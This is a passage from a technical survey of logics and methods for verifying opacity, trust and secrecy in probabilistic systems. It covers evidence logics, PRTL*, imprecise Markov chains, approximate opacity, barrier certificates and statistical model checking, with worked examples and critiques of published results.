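A different approach leaves out the explaining model and describes only what a user knows, believes and has evidence for. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, start from Humphreys's definition and note that he does not say what knowledge is. Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier pointed out that such a belief may be true only by luck. Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore define opacity in terms of justification. An algorithm is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent lacks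 a justification for its input, its procedure or its output.

Their example is a neural network for face recognition:

- The input is opaque if the user doesn't know which images the developers trained the network on.
- The procedure is opaque if the user doesn't know what the hidden layers do, for example because she has never heard of a convolution.
- The output is opaque if it conflicts with the user's beliefs, as when the network reports two different people and she knows that both photos show the same person.

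A user can fail the output condition by disagreeing with an answer as well as by not understanding it. An engineer who knows exactly why the network gave a wrong answer still disbelieves that answer, so the network counts as opaque to her. A gullible user who believes every answer always meets the condition.

In the logic, K a means that the agent knows the input data a, □ α means that she has evidence for the procedure α, and B p means that she believes the output p. The algorithm is opaque if

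¬K a ∨ ¬□ α ∨ ¬B p.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo interpret these operators in evidence models adapted from work by van Benthem and colleagues. A model contains a set of possible worlds, and each piece of evidence is a set of worlds. K a is true if a belongs to every world. □ α is true if α belongs to every world in at least one piece of evidence. The agent's beliefs depend on every largest possible collection of mutually consistent pieces of evidence. The agent believes whatever holds in all the worlds that any of these collections leaves open.

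One of their models has four worlds, w, v₁, v₂ and v₃. One piece of evidence contains all four, and the other contains w, v₁ and v₂. The procedure holds in these three worlds, so the agent has evidence for it. The output holds in all four, so she believes it. But the input data are missing from v₂, so she doesn't know them, and the algorithm is opaque. This condition is very strict, since a user of the face recognition network would have to rule out every alternative to the actual training set.

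### Quantifying over images

Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, criticise the earlier logic as too idealised and note that it doesn't represent how input, procedure and output are connected. They replace it with a first-order evidence logic, which has variables for images, predicates for their features, and a relation R that connects an image, its features and the classifier's target. They also move the training data from the input to the procedure, and the input is now the set of images the user wants to classify.

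Their example is a classifier that recognises dogs by head shape, nose shape and whisker length. A user gives it a photo of a cat whose head matches a dog's but whose nose and whiskers don't. In the table, F(a) means that photo a has this combination of features, and R(x) means that the process evaluates image x by its features.

| Source | Justification | How the user can lack it |
|---|---|---|
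| Input | ¬K ¬F(a): she considers the match possible | She is convinced that a cat's head can't match a dog's |
| Procedure | ∀x □ R(x): for every image, she has evidence for the process | She has evidence for the cat photo but not for a photo of a wolf |
| Output | ¬B ¬R(a): she does not disbelieve the result | The classifier reports a dog, and she believes that it is a cat |

The quantifier distinguishes a user who understands one classification from a user who understands them all. Its position also matters, because ∀x □ R(x) allows different evidence for each image. A user with a separate explanation for every image therefore meets the condition even if she doesn't know how the classifier works in general. The formula □ ∀x R(x) would require a single piece of evidence that covers all images, which is closer to understanding the classifier as a whole.

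The new conditions for input and output have the opposite fault to the old ones, because a user can satisfy them through ignorance. Someone who has never seen a dog doesn't rule out any combination of features or disbelieve any answer, so she counts as justified about both, while a vet who spots the mistake does not. Only the condition for the procedure requires the user to have learned anything about the classifier. A better compromise might be to require positive evidence, but not certainty, for all three components.

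The formal definition of opacity also differs from the verbal one. As printed, it makes a classifier opaque only if every input image lacks some justification, so a user who disbelieved one result out of a thousand could find the classifier neither opaque nor transparent. To match the verbal definition, it should require only one image that lacks a justification.

Neither paper provides a proof system or a model-checking algorithm. These logics can make definitions of opacity precise, but an engineer could not use them to verify a real classifier without further work.

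### Trustworthy systems and trusting users

Trustworthiness in ATCTL and Ex-PCTL depends on two models, not on what anyone believes about them. Trust is a user's attitude, and a user may trust an unreliable system or distrust a reliable one.

In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero call a system trustworthy for an output if the frequency of that output over a number of trials stays close enough to its expected probability. People may expect different things from the same system, so they may disagree about whether it is trustworthy. A user has a basic kind of trust in a system if she has evidence that it behaves as she expects. A more demanding kind also requires that the particular output fit her background beliefs.

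Petrolo and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a good record that labels a Siberian husky as a wolf. A layperson accepts the label, but a dog trainer does not. She still trusts the classifier in the basic sense because she knows that one error doesn't ruin its record. They liken basic trust to frequentist statistics, which relies on test results alone, and the demanding kind to Bayesian statistics, which also uses prior beliefs.

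Suppose the classifier labels 95% of wolves and 5% of huskies as wolves. For a layperson who thinks both animals equally likely, a "wolf" label raises the probability of a wolf to 0.95. For a trainer who is already 99% sure that the animal is a husky, it raises the probability only from 0.01 to about 0.16. Two users who agree on the classifier's error rates can therefore draw different conclusions from the same label.

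### Trust that changes over time

Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) introduced a logic for trust called PRTL\* (probabilistic rational temporal logic) in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) developed it further in a longer paper with the same title. PRTL\* adds operators for beliefs, goals, intentions, capabilities and trust to PCTL\*, a version of PCTL in which temporal operators can nest freely.

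The trust operators formalise a theory by Falcone and Castelfranchi. In competence trust, agent A believes agent B can do a task. In disposition trust, A believes B is willing to do it. In dependence trust, A believes she needs B for the task, or is at least better off relying on B. Competence and dependence trust apply naturally to a doctor's trust in the pneumonia network. Disposition trust applies better to a colleague, or a robot with its own goals, than to a classifier.

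Trust comes in degrees. *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions* gives the example of an agent with 99% trust in another agent's ability or willingness to perform a task. In PRTL\*, the degree of agent A's trust in agent B is an expectation weighted by A's beliefs. In the simplest case, it is the probability that B will complete the task, averaged over the states the system may be in, with A's beliefs about those states as weights.

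A trust game illustrates this. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the $15 into $40. He then either shares it, so that each has $20, or keeps it all. If both care only about money, Bob will keep everything, so Alice will not invest. Huang and colleagues note that experiments have not confirmed this prediction.

PRTL\* lets Alice take Bob's character into account. Her preference functions give the probabilities that she assigns to his possible goals and intentions, based on experience or social norms. Suppose she thinks that Bob is equally likely to be generous, in which case he shares with probability 0.9, or selfish, in which case he shares with probability 0.2. Her trust that he will share is

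0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

Investing is then worth $11 on average, slightly more than the $10 she already has. If they play again, Alice updates her trust using Bayes' theorem, to 0.77 if Bob shared the first time or 0.28 if he kept the money. At 0.28, investing is worth only about $5.60. A PRTL\* formula can express, for example, that Alice's trust will eventually exceed 0.7 with probability at least 0.9.

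A user's trust can also stay the same when a system changes. If new X-ray machines make the pneumonia network miss more cases, a doctor who hasn't seen any of these misses has no reason to trust it less. Huang and colleagues give a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot as an example of such overtrust.

Model checking PRTL\* is undecidable in general because, according to Huang and colleagues, beliefs and trust depend on the whole history, so the model unfolds into an infinite tree. They identify restrictions on the logic and the system that make the problem decidable, and in some cases tractable. A fixed time limit can help by making the number of histories finite. If a formula concerns only the next ten steps of a chain and the user sees one of three signals at each step, there are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories to check.

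The 2017 version makes two further simplifications. The agents' mental states determine their actions, so the model checker doesn't have to check different strategies. The logic also represents only one agent's beliefs, so a formula can't express that a doctor trusts a colleague who trusts the network.

### What the logics assume about users

Each formalism captures some access opacity, but at the price of an idealised user.

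| Formalism | Opacity it can represent | What it assumes about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-PCTL | Access to states of the learned model | Recognises every property of an accessible state |
| Evidence logic (2022) | Access to training data and procedure | Believes everything that follows from her beliefs |
| First-order evidence logic (2023) | Access to the procedure, and partly inferential opacity | The same, and she understands the features |
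| PRTL\* | Hidden states, goals and intentions | Knows the transition probabilities, remembers every observation and applies Bayes' theorem without error |

Ex-PCTL has no knowledge operator, but it still assumes a kind of logical omniscience. A physician with access to state 4 automatically has access to the fact that it satisfies P=1[F p], even though she would have to analyse the whole chain to find this out.

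In the evidence logics, K and B have the usual problem of logical omniscience, but the evidence operator □ is more realistic. An agent may have one piece of evidence for φ and another for ψ without having any for "φ and ψ", because no single piece needs to support both. She may also have evidence both for and against φ. But if φ implies ψ, any piece of evidence for φ is also evidence for ψ, so the operator still idealises a user who can read all of a network's weights.

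These logics mostly cannot represent semantic opacity because the user automatically understands every label, such as the shape of the nose in the dog classifier. None of them represents link opacity either. A doctor could meet every condition for transparency and still not know whether the pneumonia network responds to the disease or to the X-ray machine, because the models contain no causal relations between the two.

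The user in PRTL\* is more like the intruder in secrecy problems than the puzzled user of a neural network, because she knows how the system works and is uncertain only about its hidden state. A modeller can represent some uncertainty about the design by adding a hidden first step that selects one of several candidate designs. The user then also has beliefs about which design was selected, and she can learn which one from the system's behaviour. This works for a handful of designs, but listing every network that a set of training data could have produced isn't feasible.

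## Verification with a known model: uncertain probabilities and continuous states

An ordinary PCTL model checker needs a finite Markov chain with an exact, unchanging probability on every transition. Engineers rarely have such a chain. They may know only that a component fails between 2% and 6% of the time, or its failure rate may rise as it wears. A physical quantity such as traffic density has infinitely many possible values, so a finite chain can only approximate it.

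### Sets of probabilities

One way to handle an unknown probability is to replace it with a parameter and solve the equations algebraically. Termine notes that the algebra limits this method to small models. He instead uses imprecise Markov chains, in which each state has a set of possible distributions over the next states. Each set must contain every mixture of its members and be defined by finitely many linear constraints, such as "the probability of failure is between 0.02 and 0.06". The constraints can come from experts or data.

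An imprecise Markov chain represents every random process whose next-step probabilities stay within the set allowed for the current state. These probabilities may change from step to step and depend on earlier states. The chain can therefore represent a component whose failure rate drifts from 0.02 to 0.06 without the engineer having to model the wear.

Each of these processes has its own probability of reaching a set of states B. The lower hitting probability is the smallest of these values, and the upper hitting probability is the largest. The upper one is the minimal non-negative solution of the usual hitting probability equations, with a maximum added for states outside B:

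h(s) = max Σ p(s′) · h(s′), over all distributions p in the set for s.

The lower one uses a minimum instead of the maximum. The sum and the constraints are linear in p, so each maximisation is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The iterative method for ordinary chains still works, except that each round now solves one linear program per state.

### A formula that holds, one that fails and one left open

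Suppose a machine is running a secret job. At each step it finishes safely with probability 0.18, leaks the secret with probability between 0.02 and 0.06, and otherwise keeps running. The model has three states, run, leak and safe, and the machine never leaves leak or safe once it enters them. The probability of staying in run is between 0.76 and 0.80, because the probabilities of the three outcomes must sum to 1.

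The upper probability of a leak comes from moving as much probability as possible from run to leak:

h = 0.06 + 0.76 · h, so h = 0.06/0.24 = 0.25.

The lower probability satisfies h = 0.02 + 0.80 · h, so it is 0.10. The iteration gives 0.06, 0.106 and 0.140 as it approaches the upper value.

| Requirement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P≤0.3[F leak] | Holds | Even the upper probability is only 0.25 |
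| P≤0.05[F leak] | Fails | Even the lower probability is 0.10 |
| P≤0.2[F leak] | Undecided | Some compatible processes meet it and others don't |

Settling the third requirement takes better information rather than more computation. If the engineer shows that the chance of a leak never exceeds 0.045 per step, the upper probability falls to 0.045/0.225 = 0.2 and the requirement holds.

### EIPCTL

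Termine's logic for such models is Epistemic Imprecise PCTL (EIPCTL). It replaces the PCTL operator P with operators for the lower and upper probabilities, which can be written Pmin and Pmax. A third operator, P_J[ψ], means that both bounds lie in the interval J. The logic also has the knowledge operator K, its group versions, and operators for upper and lower degrees of belief.

Every EIPCTL formula is either true or false in a given state. For the machine, Pmax≤0.2[F leak] is false and Pmin≤0.2[F leak] is true, so the original requirement is undecided. A designer needs Pmax to guarantee an upper limit and Pmin to guarantee a lower limit. The negation of Pmax≤0.2[F leak] means only that the probability of a leak might exceed 0.2.

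With K, the logic can express secrecy requirements under uncertainty. Suppose that after a secret job, the two-job device shows the revealing signal b with probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The observer then learns the secret with probability between 0.015 and 0.045, so Pmax≤0.05[F K secret] holds.

An interval that starts at 0 is harder to handle because the transition may not exist. If the ordinary job shows b with a probability between 0 and 0.1, it might not provide cover for the secret job. K depends only on which states look alike, so if the model includes the doubtful state, that state counts as cover even if the system never enters it. A cautious designer would also check the model without such transitions.

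### What the computation costs

Termine's analysis gives model checking with imprecise probabilities a complexity polynomial in the number of states multiplied by the number of rounds. Because he gives no limit on the rounds, this doesn't establish his conclusion that the complexity remains polynomial in the number of states, and so is no higher than with precise probabilities. A different method avoids this problem by using linear programming duality. One larger linear program can compute the upper probabilities of all states at once, and its size is polynomial in the number of states and constraints.

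The number of rounds matters in Termine's case study on the cost of treating geriatric patients. Acute care costs £100 a day and long-term care £50, until the patient is discharged or dies. Three hospital departments have different transition rates. Termine turns each distribution into a set by mixing in an arbitrary distribution with a weight of 3%. Because the hospital doesn't know which department a patient comes from, Termine's most cautious model combines the intervals of all three.

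The budget is £40,000 per patient. Termine reports an upper expected cost of £29,561 for patients who start in acute care and £42,343 for those who start in long-term care, so the second group may exceed the budget. But the lowest daily rate of leaving long-term care in this model is 0.97 × 0.12%, or about 0.116%, which gives an expected cost of about £42,955. The iteration reaches £42,343 after 3,650 rounds, or ten years of daily steps, so Termine probably stopped it there. The error is small in this case, but the iteration approaches upper bounds from below, so stopping early always makes a system look safer or cheaper than it may be.

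Termine also reports that, for both groups, costs stay within the budget with probability at least 0.95. For long-term patients this can't be true of the lower probability. The budget pays for 800 days of long-term care, and at the first department's original rate a patient leaves within that time with probability

1 − 0.9988⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62.

The claim can hold only for the upper probability, meaning patients might leave in time under the most favourable rates. That doesn't support his conclusion that an overrun is unlikely.

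### When the bounds are too wide

The bounds are valid only if the real probabilities always stay inside the sets. They can also be much wider than necessary, because an imprecise chain treats the set for each state separately. Suppose a leak requires two successive events, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is a fixed but unknown number between 0.2 and 0.8. The true probability of a leak, p(1 − p), is between 0.16 and 0.25. The imprecise chain lets each event have its own value of p, so its bounds are 0.04 and 0.64. When an unknown number affects many transitions, a parametric model can be much more informative if it is small enough to solve.

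### An observer with limited precision

In a system with continuous outputs, two runs rarely give exactly the same readings, so an observer with perfect instruments could almost always tell them apart. In *On Approximate Opacity of Stochastic Control Systems*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2024) assume instead that the observer can't distinguish two sequences of readings that differ by at most ε at every step.

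For initial-state opacity, a run is secure if some possible run from a non-secret initial state gives readings within ε of its readings. For current-state opacity, every prefix of the run must have readings within ε of those from some possible run that ends in a non-secret state. A system is (ε, λ)-approximately opaque over n steps if, from every initial state and for every sequence of control inputs, the run is secure with probability at least λ. A guarantee for a large ε is weak because it applies only to observers with imprecise instruments.

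For finite systems, Liu and colleagues build an observer that accounts for ε and compute the maximum probability of a revealing run. In their first example, the secret initial state A and the non-secret initial state B both have output 0.1. The system stays in A for another step with probability 0.1, but always leaves B at the next step. A second output of 0.1 therefore reveals that the system started in A, and the system is (0, 0.9)-approximately initial-state opaque over any number of steps. They give 0.8 as the corresponding value for current-state opacity.

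This check takes time polynomial in the size of the observer, but the observer can still grow exponentially with the size of the system. For initial-state opacity, the observer tracks sets of pairs of states, and a system with m states has 2^(m²) such sets.

### Carrying a bound back from a finite model

A continuous system has too many states for this procedure, so Liu and colleagues first approximate it with a finite abstraction. They divide the state space into cells and choose one point to represent each cell. In the abstraction, the probability of moving from one point to another is the probability that the original system moves from the first point into the second point's cell.

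A relation between the original states and the points then measures how good the approximation is. For initial-state opacity, it must meet three conditions:

- Every secret initial state has a related secret initial point, and every non-secret initial point has a related non-secret initial state.
- The readings of related states differ by at most g.
- Whatever input one system receives, the other has an input after which their next states are again related with probability at least 1 − δ.

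If the finite model is (ε, λ)-approximately opaque over n steps, the original system is approximately opaque with precision ε + 2g and probability

(1 − γ)(λ − γ), where γ = 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

γ bounds the probability that the two systems stop matching within n steps. The proof matches the original run to one in the finite model, then matches a similar-looking non-secret run there back to the original system. Each match can add g to the difference in readings and reduces the probability, so both effects appear twice.

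Liu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a three-state model of a six-state system, for which g and δ are both 0.1. The three-state model is (0.2, 1)-approximately opaque, so the six-state system is (0.4, 0.81ⁿ)-approximately opaque. The guaranteed probability falls from 0.81 for one step to 0.12 for ten.

If λ is 1, the bound is (1 − δ)²ⁿ. To guarantee a probability of 0.95 over 100 steps, δ must be at most about 0.00026. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes vacuous as n approaches infinity.

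### The traffic case study

The main case study models a stretch of road with a traffic light in 30-second steps. The state is the traffic density, between 0 and 3, and the observer sees 0.1 times the density. At each step the new density is a tenth of the old one, plus 0.5 if the light is green, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The initial density is between 2 and 3, and the secret is that it was at least 2.5, which might reveal that vehicles were gathering.

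A coarse grid gives a six-state finite model that is (0.05, 1)-approximately initial-state opaque. With g = 1 and δ = 0.15, the theorem then implies that the road is (2.05, 0.7225ⁿ)-approximately opaque. The guaranteed probability falls below 0.2 after five steps, or two and a half minutes.

This guarantee has no practical use because all the readings lie between 0 and 0.3. An observer with a precision of 2.05 can't distinguish any two of them, so every run is certain to be secure from that observer.

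Liu and colleagues say that they chose a coarse grid to keep the drawing simple and that a finer one would give a better approximation. But a finer grid alone can't solve the problem. For this road, their condition on the grid is

largest rounding error ≤ 10g · (δ − 0.1),

so δ must stay above 0.1 even for extremely small cells. The guaranteed probability is then less than 0.81ⁿ, which is below 0.2 after eight steps. This contradicts their remark that a suitable grid exists for any desired δ.

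The proof loses so much because it uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large gap between the two systems using only the average gap. The road is in fact opaque with probability 1 for any precision above 0.05, over any number of steps, as long as the noise doesn't push the density out of its range. If two runs have the same inputs and the same noise, the difference between their densities shrinks to a tenth at every step. A run that starts at density 3 and one that starts just below 2.5 therefore have readings slightly more than 0.05 apart at first, and then much closer. A relation based on shared noise would also work far better for the finite model, because it could keep δ at 0.

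The method for building the abstraction also requires a form of stability in which runs with similar inputs move closer together on average, so it doesn't apply to systems that amplify small differences. For current-state opacity, the designer must enlarge the secret set in the finite model by the largest distance the relation allows between a state and its point. With the road's parameters, that distance is 10, which is more than the whole range of densities, so every point would become secret.

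Even with a tight bound, the observer could be almost certain of the secret, because a single unlikely non-secret run is enough to make a run secure. The modified two-job device is an example.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function on the states that satisfies certain inequalities. These inequalities imply a probability bound without the need for a grid. Earlier methods of this kind used a separate construction for each property, such as infinite-step opacity. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes one construction for several properties, including opacity and detectability, all written in a version of HyperLTL for finite runs. The paper's definition of current-state opacity is weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the last of T steps.

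The method runs two copies of the system. The noise in the first is random, while a hypothetical player chooses the noise in the second. For opacity, the player tries to produce a non-secret run whose readings stay within ε of the first copy's. An automaton tracks whether the player is succeeding. If the player can succeed with probability p, the first copy's run is secure with probability at least p.

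A certificate V assigns a number to every combination of the two states, the automaton's state and the time. In its simplest form it must meet two conditions:

- At time T, V is at most 1 if the player has succeeded and at most 0 otherwise.
- At every earlier time, the player has a choice after which the expected value of V is at least its present value plus a constant β.

The expected value of V therefore grows by at least β per step, and at the end it can't exceed the probability of success. So this probability is at least the initial value of V plus T · β.

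Suppose the player has a non-secret starting state with a similar reading and can match each later reading with probability 0.99. Let V be 0.99^(T − t) at time t if all the readings so far match, and 0 otherwise. This function meets both conditions with β = 0, so a ten-step run is secure with probability at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

The bound can be very loose because the player must choose each step's noise without seeing the first copy's noise for that step. For example, if the next state is 0.9 times the present one plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the observer reads the state with precision 0.5, the player's best guess matches the next reading with probability 0.79. The probability of matching ten in a row is then only about 0.09, and no certificate of this kind can prove a higher bound. But if a non-secret start has a similar first reading, the true probability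 that a matching non-secret run exists is 1, because normal noise can take any value.

### The detectability result

Cui and colleagues' only case study tests their method on detectability rather than opacity. Detectability requires that the observer can determine the final state to within a given distance. The case study uses the same system over ten steps, with initial states between −2 and 2, but the observer reads the square of the state. The observer's precision is 0.5, and all possible final states must lie within 0.8 of each other. Cui and colleagues report a certified probability of at least 0.9699 and a simulation estimate of 0.998.

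These figures can't be right for the property as defined. Squaring removes the sign, so every run has a mirror image with opposite signs and identical readings. The observer therefore can't tell the final state x from −x, and these are within 0.8 of each other only if x is between −0.4 and 0.4. That happens with probability at most about 0.36, whatever the initial state.

At least part of the problem is the way the property is reduced to a game. Detectability must hold for all runs that look like the first one, so the player now tries to find a counterexample. A player who can't see the first copy's future noise can't reliably produce the mirror image and will miss counterexamples. The player's limited information makes the bound for opacity too low, which is safe, but can make the bound for detectability too high.

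The certificate is also uncertain. Cui and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 pairs of runs to serve as V, then checked the conditions on a grid of 2,500 pairs of states at each time step. They found no violations, but the conditions must hold for all real numbers, including those between grid points and outside the grid. Other methods, such as restricting V to polynomials or using an automated solver, can prove that the conditions hold everywhere, but Cui and colleagues note that these methods scale poorly to larger systems. Any function that provably meets the conditions gives a valid bound, however it was found.

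## Testing a black box by sampling its runs

Model checkers and barrier certificates need a mathematical description of the system. A hospital that buys a pneumonia network or a chat server may not get one, in which case its testers can only run the product and record what it does. Statistical model checking uses these records. A tester collects independent runs, checks whether each one satisfies a formula ψ, and uses the share that do to estimate the probability of ψ or to decide whether P≥r[ψ] holds.

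The tester doesn't need to know the states or the transition probabilities, and the size of the system matters mainly because it affects how long each run takes. But every answer has some probability of being wrong, which the tester must control or at least report. The tester must also be able to determine from a finite run whether ψ is true, so most methods require "until" formulas to have a deadline.

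### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability of ψ and p̂ the share of n runs that satisfy it. Write X = 1 for a run that satisfies ψ and X = 0 for one that doesn't. For any positive number c, Markov's inequality gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−cnε) · Mⁿ,

where M is the expected value of e^(c(X − p)) for a single run. Hoeffding proved that M is at most e^(c²/8), whatever the value of p. The bound is then exp(−cnε + nc²/8), which is smallest for c = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Underestimates obey the same bound, so

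P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, the tester sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

| Error ε | Confidence 1 − δ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

Increasing precision takes many more runs than increasing confidence. Cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the number of runs by 100, while cutting the risk of a wrong answer from 5% to 0.1% roughly doubles it.

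The two-job device shows signal a with probability 0.62, so 18,445 runs will probably give an estimate between 0.61 and 0.63. That is enough to accept P≥0.6[F a]. If the threshold were exactly 0.62, no number of runs could reliably show whether the device meets it.

A tester who sees no failures can use a much tighter bound. If each run fails with probability p, then all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.003. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality would give a bound of 0.039.

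Sampling more runs can lower the upper bound on the probability of a failure, but never to zero. A tester needs about three million runs without a failure to show that it occurs in fewer than one run in a million, whereas a model checker can prove from a small Markov chain that the probability is exactly 0.

### Stopping early

A tester who only wants to know whether p is above or below a threshold r can often stop much sooner. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, adapt to comparisons between runs, examines the evidence after every run. It assumes that p lies outside an indifference region from r − ε to r + ε, and compares the two values at the edges. If T of the first N runs satisfy ψ, the log-likelihood of a value x is

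L(x) = T · ln x + (N − T) · ln(1 − x).

When the tester accepts the same probability α of either mistake, sampling stops as soon as L(r + ε) and L(r − ε) differ by more than ln((1 − α)/α). The value with the higher likelihood wins. (For unequal error rates, the thresholds that Wang and colleagues print are wrong, but their experiments use equal ones.)

Suppose a tester checks P≥0.6[F a] on the device with an indifference region from 0.58 to 0.62 and α = 0.01. The test stops when the log-likelihood ratio reaches ln 99, about 4.6, in either direction. Each run that shows a raises the ratio by 0.067, and every other run lowers it by 0.100. If the true probability of a is 0.62, the test needs about 1,360 runs on average. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 3,240, or 5,757 if the number is set by Hoeffding's inequality. If the true probability were 0.9, the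 sequential test would stop after about 92 runs.

The stated error rates no longer apply if p is inside the indifference region. With p = 0.6, the test would stop after about 3,160 runs on average, but its answer would be little better than a coin flip. A tester of a black box can't check beforehand that p lies outside the region. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang and Zarei, 2019) avoids this assumption by computing the significance level directly from the samples. With this method, nobody knows in advance how many samples a given level will take.

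### When only stored runs are available

Sequential testing requires new runs on demand. In *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) use "black box" more narrowly, for a system already in use, such as a large network, that a tester can watch but not restart from a chosen state. The tester has a fixed set of recorded runs and can't collect more when the evidence is weak.

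No method can then promise a chosen error rate, so Sen and colleagues report a p-value with each answer, which is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong for the answer if it were false. Their algorithm can also answer "don't know" for formulas with one probability operator inside another.

VeStA's developers tested the tool on a robot that crosses an n × n grid while a janitor gets in its way. The robot must reach the far corner in time with probability at least 0.9 and stay in contact with its base on the way. The requirement holds for grids up to 13 × 13. Near that size the true probability is close to 0.9, and the tool needed far more runs to reach a p-value of about 10⁻⁸.

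A year later, Younes's *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* corrected and extended this method. In one example, a system must reach a certain state within 100 time units with probability at least 0.9, but the true probability is about 0.63. If 63 of 100 stored runs reach the state in time, the method rejects the requirement with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

Suppose that all the recordings stop before time 50. About 39 runs will have reached the state by then, and the other 61 are undecided. A tester who discards the undecided runs has 39 successes out of 39 and wrongly accepts the requirement with a p-value of 0.016. The remaining sample is biased because early successes are easier to record than late failures. Younes instead counts the undecided runs first as all successes and then as all failures, and reports the resulting range of p-values. For accepting the requirement,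 the range is from about 0.00003 to almost 1, so the recordings are not enough to decide whether the requirement holds.

Younes also objects to how Sen and colleagues handle nested probability operators. To estimate what happens after a state s, they use the rest of every run that passes through s, whatever came before. This is valid for a Markov chain, where the future depends only on the current state. But if a machine wears out and the record shows only "running", recordings of old machines would make a new one look unreliable. Without the Markov assumption, only runs with the same history can be used, and there may be just one.

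Younes also argues that Sen and colleagues confuse the p-value with the probability that the test accepts a false statement. They chose their sample sizes by hand after earlier trials, so a small p-value in their experiments doesn't mean that the method reliably produces one. Younes's own rule always accepts the answer with the smaller p-value, but that answer isn't always informative either. In one example, a formula requires a property to hold with probability at least 0.01, and 5 of 501 runs have the property. His rule accepts the formula with a p-value of 0.562, and the earlier method rejects it with a p-value of 0.614. Both p-values are so high that an engineer should treat the result as undecided.

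Younes recommends stored-run methods only for systems that a tester can't run on demand. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha's *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems* extends the approach to "until" formulas without a deadline, but for these the tester needs a model to simulate.

### Why opacity is harder to sample

Because opacity compares runs with each other, whether b reveals the secret depends partly on runs that the tester hasn't seen yet.

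Suppose the tester, unlike the intruder, can see which job ran. Of 1,000 runs, about 300 execute the secret job, and about 30 of these show b. None of the roughly 700 ordinary runs shows b. By the 3/n rule, the tester can be 95% confident that an ordinary job shows b with probability at most 3/700, or about 0.004. If b appears after the secret job in 3% of all runs, an intruder who sees b should assign a probability of at least about 0.91 to the secret job having run. But the tester can't conclude that b reveals the secret with certainty, since the next ordinary run might show b.

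One ordinary run with signal b would prove that b is ambiguous. Sampling can therefore confirm that an observation protects the secret, but not that it reveals the secret. It also cannot prove that the whole system is opaque, because a revealing observation may not have appeared yet.

A natural estimate of the disclosure D is the share of runs whose observation appeared only in secret runs within the sample. This works for three signals but fails badly when the device can show many different outputs. Suppose the device always shows a, followed by a random 20-bit number unrelated to the job, so the true disclosure is 0. There are 1,048,576 possible numbers, so hardly any appears twice in 1,000 runs. Almost every secret run therefore looks revealing, and the estimate is about 0.30.

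The tester could ignore the number and compare only the signals. The estimate would then be right for this device but wrong for one that encodes the job in the number's last digit. Deciding which parts of a display matter requires some knowledge of the system, which a black-box tester lacks.

Estimating the intruder's belief after a particular observation is easier, but slow when the observation is rare. To estimate the probability of the secret given b to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, the tester needs 738 runs that show b. On the original device, b appears in 3% of runs, so the tester needs about 24,600 runs in total. A signal that appears once in a million runs would require hundreds of millions of runs.

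### Sampling pairs of runs

Statistical methods have had more success with requirements that compare probabilities, such as those expressed in HyperPCTL. Wang and colleagues extend that logic to HyperPCTL\*, in which a probability operator can range over several runs at once. Testing a formula about two runs requires sampling runs in pairs, and each pair gives one yes-or-no result.

To compare two probabilities p₁ and p₂, their test treats (p₁, p₂) as a point in a square. A requirement that the two differ by at most 0.05 corresponds to a band along the diagonal, and the indifference region is a strip along each edge of the band. After each round of sampling, the algorithm picks the two points, one on each side of the strip, that would be hardest to tell apart, and applies the sequential test to them. The region that meets the requirement must be convex, but testers can divide other regions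 into convex pieces.

| System | Finding | Samples | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GabFeed chat server | Running time leaks information about the secret key | 370–6,200 | 0.5–11 |
| Parallel program, 20–100 threads | Public output depends on secret input | 650–7,600 | 0.5–7 |
| Dining cryptographers, 100 or 1,000 people | Anonymity holds within the tolerance | 280–1,100 | 0.1–3 |
| Cache with random replacement | Performance requirement holds | 110–11,000 | 0.1–29 |

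Wang and colleagues ran each test 100 times with error rates of 1%, and at least 98 answers were correct in every setting. The model of the 1,000 cryptographers has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, too many for any algorithm to list, but the test needed only about 1,100 samples.

For the parallel program, where the true probabilities are far from the boundary, making the indifference region ten times narrower required about ten times as many samples. For a system at the edge of the region, the same change would require about 100 times as many, so these figures don't show how many samples difficult cases need. Wang and colleagues also used known answers to check that the systems lay outside the indifference region, which isn't possible with a real black box.

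The tolerance matters just as much for secrecy. With a tolerance of 0.05, an output passes the test if it appears in 4% of runs with one secret and never with the other, even though each appearance reveals the secret completely.

### Estimating leakage and worst cases

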